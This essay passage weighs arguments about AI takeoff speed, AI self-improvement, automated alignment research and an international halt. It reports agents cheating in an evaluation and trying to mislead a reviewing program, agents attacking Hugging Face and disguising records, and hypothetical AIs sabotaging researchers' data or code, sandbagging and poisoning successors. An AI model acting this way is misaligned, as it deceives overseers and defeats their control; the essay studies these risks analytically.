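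Faster progress shortens the time between the two levels. If they were two years apart at today's pace, progress ten times faster would cut the time developers have to study the plotting from two years to about ten weeks.

Early warnings also help only if developers respond to them. *Contra Collier on IABIED* describes warning signs that kept appearing in 2025, a few at a time, but were not blatant enough to make most developers change their plans. A slow takeoff gives people more time to notice such signs, but it also gives more companies, including careless ones, time to reach the same level of capability.

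### A slow way to lose

A smooth takeoff could also end badly without any single failed attempt. Suppose the first very capable AI systems behave fairly well, experiments on them are informative, and good defences stop any one system from taking over. Suppose also that nobody fully solves alignment and no authority or coalition can set rules for everyone.

Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so some of them would probably gather resources and multiply as fast as they could. Even a small group like this would eventually outnumber the rest. If it started as 1 per cent of all AI systems and grew by 20 per cent a year while the others grew by 10 per cent, it would make up half of the total after about 53 years. There might be plenty of room for everyone until then, but resources in the solar system are finite, and humans would be poor competitors for them.

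This argument borrows from Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a 2008 debate, although Hanson seems much less troubled by the outcome it describes. A 2025 version gives a very uncertain guess that most biological humans would die out within 10 to 80 years of such a takeoff. The argument assumes that competition continues for a long time and that nobody can restrain it. But AI systems that cared about people, or about anything else that competition would destroy, might agree on restraints while they were still the majority.

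In this scenario, unlike in "AGI Ruin", people would have many chances to correct mistakes, but they would become less able to do so as the machines' share of resources grew. The scenario is therefore a reason to doubt that a slow takeoff would be enough to keep people safe. It doesn't support the claim that alignment research is pointless, because in the scenario alignment hasn't been properly solved.

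### Combining speed and difficulty

Takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment are separate questions, and nobody knows the answer to either. Christiano points out that society has put very little total effort into alignment. He considers MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that would let people shut it down weak evidence that no such AI is possible. He adds that the problem may well be very hard, and that people may fail to solve it even if it is easy.

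In the table below, alignment is "easy" if methods that work on weaker systems mostly keep working on a superintelligence, and "hard" if fatal failures appear only in systems that can already defeat humanity.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Developers could succeed on the first attempt, but they would have little time to fix even visible failures. Work done before the takeoff would matter most. | Failure is very likely unless researchers have found the solution beforehand. This is the case that "AGI Ruin" describes, and the one in which a halt would help most. |
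| **Slow takeoff** | Trial and error on weaker systems would probably be enough. The main dangers would be carelessness, competition between companies, and a gradual loss of control. | Developers would fix the visible failures and might become overconfident. Extra time would help only if they used it to predict the remaining failures, or stopped before building a dangerous system. |

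## Whether AI systems could solve alignment for themselves or for us

Step 5 of the argument, the failure of alignment research, assumes that only people face the alignment problem and that they work on it at human speed. But an AI that builds a more capable successor also has to make sure the successor shares its goals. If that is very hard, a cautious AI might decline to improve itself, and a fast takeoff might never start. AI might also speed up people's alignment research as much as it speeds up capabilities research.

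### An AI's problem with its successor

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short post from 2023, makes the basic argument that an AI has a good reason not to improve itself unless it can rule out a change in its goal. Suppose alignment is hard and people build an AI with the wrong goal. More intelligence would help the AI achieve that goal, but the more intelligent version might have a different goal and would be better at pursuing it.

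In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI with a copy of its own scoring rule. If each AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the first has created a stronger competitor for metal.

Sharing a single score would not solve the problem, because an AI may learn to value something that was correlated with a high score in training. The first AI might value bending metal into clips, while the second discovers that casting them is more efficient and comes to value casting. The second would make more paper clips, but the first would consider the second a failure.

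Researchers have seen this happen on a small scale. They trained an AI to open chests in a game where each chest needed a key and keys were scarce. When they moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value keys as well as chests.

An AI that retrained itself instead of building a separate successor would run the same risk. Salib points out that once its goals had changed, it would want to keep the new ones. To stop retraining before that happened, it might have to read its goals from its parameters, which people can't reliably do either.

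Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, only a few can build one, and nobody has yet solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a while around human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

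He also considers the possibility that AIs learn to align their successors before they learn to improve themselves. This sounds dangerous, because they would then have no reason to delay self-improvement. But he argues that this order is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably solve alignment soon too.

### Trusting a mind that you can't predict

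An AI can't predict everything a more intelligent successor will do, so it has to examine the successor's goals and how it reasons, and then trust decisions it can't foresee. Anyone who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play just as well by making those moves. Similarly, if an AI could predict all of its successor's decisions, the successor would be faster but no better at making decisions.

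In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to describe this kind of trust mathematically. A "tiling" agent approves building a very similar agent with similar goals, which approves another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

In a simple version, an agent acts only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. Its successor follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor without knowing what it will do, the first agent has to prove that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.

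Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this, even though the first agent already relies on those axioms. The theorem states that if a set of axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. An agent that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2 and that every action is safe. So an agent with consistent axioms can't prove that its own method of proof is always reliable, and it can't approve a successor that uses the same method.

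An agent can approve a successor that assumes less than it does. Suppose the first agent has 100 levels of axioms, and each level is strong enough to show that the levels below it are reliable. It can build an agent with 99 levels, which can build one with 98. After a hundred generations, the last agent can't approve any successor of this kind. This approach is unlikely to suit an AI trying to improve itself, because each generation can prove less than the one before.

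Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but these only partly solved the underlying problem. The obstacle also depends on the agent insisting on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches some conditions under which such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next.

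Today's AI systems don't prove that their actions are safe, and neither do people. Löb's theorem is therefore weak evidence that an AI would refuse to build a successor. An AI that reasons with probabilities would need enough confidence in the successor to justify the risk, and the level it needs depends on what it would lose by waiting.

### Why an AI might go ahead anyway

Some AI systems might be reckless, or might not care whether their goals survive. Caution in most systems wouldn't help much if the few incautious ones improved themselves and overtook the rest. To use invented numbers, if each of 100 systems independently had a 2 per cent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one was reckless would be 87 per cent.

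Even a cautious AI might build a successor it could fail to align if it expected a rival to replace it otherwise. Suppose it thinks a successor of its own design has a 30 per cent chance of sharing its goals, but its developers will soon replace it with a model that has only a 5 per cent chance. Building the successor would then serve its goals better than holding back.

Salib thinks rival AIs might cooperate to avoid a race more easily than people can. They could show each other their code, or they might be copies that can predict each other's choices. There might also be only a few of them at first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate in large numbers, but they had no stake in whether anyone built a successor.

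Cooperation among AIs wouldn't stop people from building better models, but Salib suggests that the AIs might stop them by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code and leading them into dead ends. This is not very reassuring, because an AI that secretly sabotages its developers' research is already out of their control.

An AI could also improve without changing its goals, by running on faster chips, making more copies of itself, or finding a more efficient way to run the same model. Salib replies that if an AI had a goal like "maximise the metal that I bend", every copy it made would be a competitor. He adds that better hardware might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

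The point about factories is weak, since an AI could rent chips or use its developer's. The point about copies depends on whether the AI's goals refer to itself. If they don't, large numbers of copies could be enough to accelerate progress, as in Ord's "labour explosion". But many efficiency gains come from training a new model, and training could change the AI's goals.

Finally, an AI might solve alignment for its own goals. The 2023 post makes an exception for this case. An AI could run experiments on copies of itself, and its goals might be simpler than human values and so easier to pass on. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on their book's website, that an AI might learn to edit its own parameters, or design a new kind of AI that is much easier to understand. Humans would then face a superintelligence that reliably pursued goals they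 didn't want it to have.

The biggest weakness of the successor argument is that companies, not AI systems, currently decide whether to build an AI's successor, and they use AI to help with the work. Salib acknowledges that people could improve AI using tools that aren't aware of their own goals, and he considers this a serious danger, but his argument doesn't apply to such tools. The growth model of recursive self-improvement requires only that AI systems do the research, not that they want to improve themselves.

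The argument makes it less likely that a misaligned AI will secretly improve itself as soon as it can, especially if alignment is as hard as pessimists believe. But an AI could wait until it had defeated humanity and then take as long as it liked to design a successor.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

An AI that could align its own successor would have skills that people need for aligning AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AIs capable of escaping human control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He therefore expects that, for at least some time before a loss of control, someone will have an AI that could do this research, but the difficulty is getting it to do so safely.

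Carlsmith thinks the scariest scenarios are those in which AI speeds up capabilities research while alignment research still depends on slow, scarce humans. He proposes aiming for something more modest than an aligned superintelligence: an AI that safely does alignment research as well as top human experts. Following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier.

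By 2026, AI systems could already do some alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) found that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a broader test.

Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known alignment failures in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents could see each other's scores before trying again. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

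The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. The table shows how much the best method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately "knows" to be false when under pressure | 82% |
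| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
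| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These percentages come from the tests on which the agents were trying to improve scores. But for every failure, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which suggests that the agents had done more than learn the quirks of particular tests.

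Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, every human idea that scored above zero failed a check on the model's general abilities.

The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts on each failure. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20 per cent. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than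 the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The check on general abilities was also loose. Its samples were small, so it could rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss. The fixed models passed it even though they followed instructions less well in all ten cases, and their scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Another experiment came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The method used only about 2,400 training examples.

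Sonnet optimised its method for the same kind of audit that produced the 65 per cent figure, so the figure may overstate its success. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, that equals about 32 per cent more computing power, a tiny step compared with the distance to superintelligence. Finally, Sonnet was following instructions, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI would choose to hold back.

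Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The agents often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, but a more capable agent might not.

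### Answers that people can't check

Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already had tests for, but Yudkowsky's objection to relying on AI for alignment concerns problems without such tests. In "AGI Ruin", he argues that no AI output can be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it. If an AI proposed a design for an aligned superintelligence, people would have to decide whether the design was sound, and a mistake could kill everyone.

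Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Most people would struggle to find the two prime factors of 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that they are 89 and 97. Some alignment research is also easier to check than to produce, and Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

The easiest alignment research to evaluate has a number that should go up or down, such as how often jailbreaks succeed. All of the experiments by Chen and colleagues are of this kind. Ordinary science is the next easiest. Researchers judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether its explanation predicts new results. People have a good record of evaluating such work, and AI researchers can run many experiments at computer speed.

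The hardest kind is conceptual research, where people can judge an answer only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include identifying new ways an AI could be dangerous and judging a safety case, an overall argument that a system is safe to use. General relativity, though a conceptual advance, doesn't count in his sense because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. People have no safe way to run an equivalent test of whether a superintelligence will remain aligned after it gains power.

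Errors in capabilities research usually show up quickly. If an AI's idea for a better training method is wrong, the new model performs badly and the company tries something else. An error in a safety case may show up only after the system is powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if they had no hidden objective, because so much of that research is hard to supervise. An AI trained to produce work that reviewers approve of may learn to make errors they don't notice, as well as to meet their standards.

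Carlsmith agrees that this is a serious problem, but he thinks people can approach it in stages. They could first automate the research that experiments can check, then use that research to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people find more of them after hearing two AIs debate. Or they could train an AI on easy physics problems and see whether it remains honest on harder ones that people can still check. That would be some evidence of how it would behave on problems too hard for people to check.

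Carlsmith's plan also has people start by judging research at the level of the best human experts, which is much easier than judging a superintelligence's work. This is a good but incomplete answer to the strongest form of Yudkowsky's objection. Human experts already disagree about which alignment research is any good, so they may not agree on when an AI has reached their level.

The plan is also much weaker if the AI is scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Such an AI could be honest on problems people can check and dishonest on the others, or it could pretend to be worse at alignment research than it is. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. The Hugging Face attack doesn't show that later models had long-term plans against people, but such plans are harder to rule out when agents disguise their records.

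The motive assumed in the successor argument would make this problem worse. An AI that cared enough about its goals to worry about its successor would have a strong reason to pass those goals on to it while appearing to follow its developers' instructions. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones in this way. They also consider using AI for oversight an unsolved problem.

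### Alignment speed and capability speed

Suppose that, at today's pace of research, a dangerous system is five years away and aligning it would take ten years. Without help from AI, researchers would have done half the alignment work when the system arrived. The table uses these invented numbers to show what would happen if AI sped up both capabilities and alignment research.

| Speed of capabilities research | Speed of alignment research | Time until the dangerous system | Alignment research done by then, in years at today's pace |
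|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 5 years | 5 |
| 10× | 10× | 6 months | 5 |
| 10× | 3× | 6 months | 1.5 |
| 10× | 20× | 6 months | 10 |
| 2× | 4× | 2.5 years | 10 |

The amount of alignment research done in time is five years' worth multiplied by the ratio of the speed of alignment research to that of capabilities research. If both speed up tenfold, researchers still finish only half the work. To finish all of it, alignment research must move at least twice as fast as capabilities research, whether progress as a whole is fast or slow. So neither a fast takeoff nor faster alignment research determines by itself whether alignment research will succeed.

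AI could speed up alignment research less than capabilities research if alignment research needs more human checking. Suppose checking by people takes up 20 per cent of the time in alignment research but only 5 per cent in capabilities research, and AI does everything else instantly. Alignment research would become five times as fast, and capabilities research 20 times as fast. If the dangerous system would have been five years away without any speed-up, it would arrive in three months, leaving time for only 1.25 years' worth of alignment research instead of five.

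Slow experiments could have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because some of the harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Their five agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each method took about half an hour to train. If each test took three days and each agent ran one at a time, 150 tests would take three months.

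Other considerations favour alignment research. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities research, so a chip shortage might slow them less. Companies also have to solve some of the same checking problems before they can automate other work, and they could assign more of their AI researchers to alignment. If a company could run 20 million AI researchers, as in Chan and colleagues' estimate, 1 per cent would be 200,000. Slowing capabilities research would also raise the ratio of alignment to capabilities research, without requiring anyone to trust an AI's alignment research.

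Speed matters as well as the ratio, because some things happen at human speed however fast the research goes. In the table, speeding up capability and alignment research by 2 and 4 times, respectively, produces as much alignment research as speeding them up by 10 and 20 times. But the slower case gives people two and a half years to examine the results and decide what to do, instead of six months.

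Nobody has measured the ratio at an AI company. Anthropic says that AI completes 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, but that figure doesn't separate alignment research from the rest, so it doesn't show whether alignment research is keeping up.

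## Alignment research compared with not building

Step 6 of the argument is that the only sound course is not to build superintelligence. Even if alignment research will probably fail, as step 5 claims, people could still be right to do it, depending on what the same effort would achieve if it went toward stopping superintelligence from being built.

### The comparison in numbers

Let b be the chance that a halt holds, so that nobody builds a superintelligence, and let q be the chance that alignment succeeds if somebody does build one. Suppose for now that both of these outcomes are good and everything else is a disaster. The chance of a good outcome is then

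b + (1−b)q

Adding one percentage point to b raises the total by 1−q points, because alignment would have succeeded in some of those cases anyway. Adding a point to q raises the total by 1−b points, because alignment makes no difference if nobody builds the machine. The table shows both effects for some invented values.

| b | q | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from one more point of b | Gain from one more point of q |
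|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | about 6% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 50% | 52.5% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1% | 50.5% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 1% | about 95% | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The first row is probably closest to a pessimist's view. Alignment's chance of success, q, is only 1 per cent, but a point of q is still worth almost as much as a point of b. If q were 50 per cent, a point of q would be worth the same and a point of b about half as much. So a low chance of success makes work on a halt more valuable without making alignment research less valuable.

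Under this formula, alignment research is pointless only if it can't raise q or if a halt is nearly certain. Hardly any people who make the pessimistic argument think a halt is nearly certain, so almost all of them need to show that research can't raise q, which is a much stronger claim than that q is low.

Whether alignment research or work on a halt does more good depends on how much the same effort would raise each probability. Suppose the chance of a halt, b, is 5 per cent, the chance that alignment succeeds without a halt, q, is 1 per cent, and a group of people could add one point to b. If they could instead add only a tenth of a point to q, working on a halt would do about ten times as much good. If they could add three points to q, alignment research would do nearly three times as much good, even though alignment would still fail 96 per cent of the time without a halt. To match one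 point of b, they would need to add about 1.04 points to q, or only 0.53 if q were already 50 per cent.

A low q is some evidence that q is hard to raise. If decades of work have produced a 1 per cent chance, another year probably won't add three percentage points. But the same reasoning applies to a halt that has a 5 per cent chance after years of campaigning. People also have different skills, and a good mathematician may be useless at negotiating treaties.

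### A halt that ends

The formula counts a halt that holds as a success, which makes sense for a permanent ban. But most proposals would end the halt when certain conditions are met. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the institute's views, calls for a halt until people can align superintelligence. They might then build it, and it could still go wrong.

Let h be the chance of a good outcome if the halt holds. The total becomes

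bh + (1−b)q

and a point of b is worth h−q. If q is 1 per cent and researchers use the halt well enough to raise h to 60 per cent, a point of b is worth 0.59. If nobody does any alignment research during the halt and people then build the machine anyway, h is also 1 per cent. The halt would have postponed the disaster, which would be worth a great deal to the people alive in the meantime, but it would not have made the disaster less likely.

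A temporary halt therefore gets most of its value from alignment research. A discovery that raised both h and q by one point would raise the total by one point, whatever the value of b. Alignment research would still be useful even if a halt were certain to hold, unless the halt were permanent.

### How each kind of work affects the other

Alignment research can make a halt more likely by producing evidence of danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he now wants AI companies to slow down for two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and agents attacked Hugging Face. He relies on METR's investigation of how the agents behaved during the attack, so safety researchers helped change the mind of someone who runs a leading AI company. Research like this could be valuable even if it never raised q.

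But alignment research could also make a halt less likely by making AI look safer than it is. Suppose b is 20 per cent and q is 10 per cent, which gives a 28 per cent chance of a good outcome. A new training method raises q to 12 per cent, but it also reassures governments, and b falls to 17 per cent. The chance of a good outcome drops to about 27 per cent. In this example, the method does harm overall if it lowers b by more than about 1.8 percentage points.

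MIRI believes something like this is already happening, and writes that the industry's alignment work often seems to serve as "a fig leaf to ward off regulation". The risk depends on the kind of research. An experiment that shows why a safety method fails could raise both b and q. A patch that hides bad behaviour without removing its cause would leave q unchanged and might lower b.

Work on a halt can backfire too. If only the careful developers stop, a careless one may build the AI first. Suppose a campaign raises b, the chance of a halt, from 10 to 15 per cent, but q, the chance of a good outcome without a halt, falls from 10 to 5 per cent because the remaining developers are more reckless. The overall chance of a good outcome then rises only from 19 per cent to about 19.3 per cent.

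### Why MIRI favours a halt

MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem, and says the problem is not on track to be solved in time. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute said it expected to prioritise policy and communications over research from then on. Its pessimism is more credible because, after more than twenty years on the problem, it had good reason to want the research to succeed. However, its failures are weaker evidence about other people's methods than about its own.

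MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response. That implies q is below 10 per cent, so if the halt were permanent, a one-point increase in b would be worth more than 0.9 points.

They also argue that even a well-funded crash programme would be unlikely to find a solution. Very few people can recognise a fatal flaw in an alignment proposal, and whoever set up the programme would have to identify them among many researchers with strong incentives to exaggerate how promising their ideas are. These experts would then need the authority to reject every bad proposal, even if that meant rejecting all of them at first.

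Step 6 depends on this kind of argument, because it concerns how far effort can raise q. The argument is more convincing about a rushed programme than about research in general. During a long halt, experts would have time to reject every proposal for ten years. MIRI expects that alignment might take several generations of researchers, so it is arguing that research needs much more time, not that research is pointless.

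### A draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a detailed plan for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The plan proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The team thinks that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

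The agreement would limit how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) developers may use to train a model. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. People could keep using today's models.

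Inspectors can't easily find software, so the plan relies on finding chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are standard AI chips, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have that many. The supply chain makes chips easier to find, because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML produces.

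The plan would also ban research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they don't like restricting research, but they see no alternative, because better algorithms would otherwise make up for the limits on training. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers.

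Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. MIRI argues that states might attack each other over superintelligence anyway, and that the agreement would give them alternatives to force and limits on its use. But a strike on another country's data centre could start a war, and the formula above doesn't include that risk.

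Scher and colleagues admit several other drawbacks. People would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They answer that superintelligence could concentrate power far more, since perhaps one to ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. This comparison is fair if the alternative is a private race, but less convincing if it is slower, better-regulated AI development.

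The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include a record of solving alignment problems over many years, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the machine. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can be confident it would be enough. They reject a short pause followed by automated alignment research, because early AI researchers might be too weak to solve the problem or might be misaligned themselves.

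### Fast software progress makes chips harder to police

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to lower their 16-chip limit at that rate, to about five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so after another one to two years inspectors would have to worry about ordinary PCs.

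If software progress were ten times faster, the limit would fall to one chip in three months and to the level of home computers in about four to six months. A single discovery could also lower the limit sharply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold. Another discovery like that would cut the safe limit from 16 chips to about two almost immediately.

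The research ban is supposed to prevent this, but AI systems that can do research would make the ban much harder to enforce. Governments can interview 10,000 people, but they can't use the same methods to find every copy of an AI system, and the copies could run on the same chips as permitted services. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone might be able to run 20 million AI researchers. If inspectors missed only 0.1 per cent of them, they would miss 20,000, which is about the number of people the ban was meant to cover.

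Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem. They wanted the halt to begin before AI could do much AI research, because afterwards governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive. The draft may already be partly out of date, given how much of its research Anthropic now leaves to AI with little supervision.

The more easily AI can improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, as step 1 of the pessimistic argument claims, the less a halt enforced through chips can achieve. If progress instead depends on large experiments, takeoff would be slower and controls on chips would be much more effective. Nobody knows which is true, because the data on how easily researchers can substitute for chips are poor. The possibility of a very fast takeoff is therefore a good reason to start a halt early, but also a reason to doubt that a late one would hold.

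Existing chips are another weakness, because a country that broke the agreement could use them to start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a country by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI and thought a milder agreement would be easier to sign.

### The case against stopping

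In 2001, Yudkowsky thought that nobody could stop the world from developing AI, and concluded that people should work on alignment. If there is no chance of preventing AI and no effort can change that, a good outcome depends entirely on AI going well once it is built. Alignment research is then the only option left, even if the chance of a good outcome is only 1 per cent.

A low chance that a halt will hold doesn't show that work on it is useless, and the same is true of alignment. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis or a near miss could change the situation quickly. Anyone who claims that alignment research is the only option left would have to argue that campaigning and preparation can't make a halt more likely, even after such a crisis.

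In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is strongest against a halt in democratic countries alone, which MIRI doesn't want either. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't make clear whether he would support a halt in every country. He also points out that Amodei never explains how Anthropic would discover, in time to stop, that it couldn't build AI safely.

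The other two reasons don't depend on what China does. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's earlier estimates of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. These estimates cover more than failed alignment, but if we use them to set q at 75 to 90 per cent, a point of b is worth only 0.1 to 0.25 points, even if the halt is permanent and has no downsides. If q is 90 per cent and losing the benefits of AI makes a world with a halt only 80 per cent as good as one with aligned superintelligence (an invented figure), a halt does more harm than good. MIRI and Amodei thus disagree about a halt largely because they disagree about q.

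Scher and colleagues would answer that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because people demand far stricter precautions in industries such as nuclear power. This is a strong argument for precautions, but whether it justifies a halt lasting decades depends on how much a slower pace could reduce the risk.

### Slowing down without stopping

The phrase "pacing the frontier" appears in a July 2026 letter of that name and in Amodei's September essay. It means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Companies would continue training models but take more time to align each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

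Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run companies more carefully, test models more thoroughly, and make progress on alignment and on understanding what happens inside models.

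If a dangerous system would otherwise arrive in six months, an extra year would triple the time available, which could make a large difference if alignment needs about two years of work. If alignment needs forty years, as MIRI's talk of several generations might suggest, two extra years would provide only a twentieth of that. If the fatal failures appear only in systems that can already defeat humanity, studying today's models for longer may not reveal them. On this view, the best pace depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows.

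Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. In November he proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such limits would target step 1 of the argument directly without stopping AI development altogether.

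Chan and colleagues make similar but more detailed proposals. They suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. This information would help show whether a shortage of chips is holding back progress, and therefore how well controls on chips might work. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that companies use only internally or don't specify what to report.

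They also suggest that governments could limit how much capability may increase in a given period, or let a company expand its automated research only after it has met certain safety conditions. Limiting each increase in capability would make developers less likely to skip the level at which a failure first shows. Data centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs, and companies could run some tests on networks with no outside connection. Governments could support alignment research with tax incentives, prizes and computing power.

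These powers have their own risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow every company except its favourite. Delay also means people wait longer for cures and other benefits. Chan and colleagues still argue that governments should prepare in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

### What had changed by December 2026

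Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

Musk's support was limited. He thought research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it would do little to slow recursive self-improvement, because companies use their best systems for research before releasing them.

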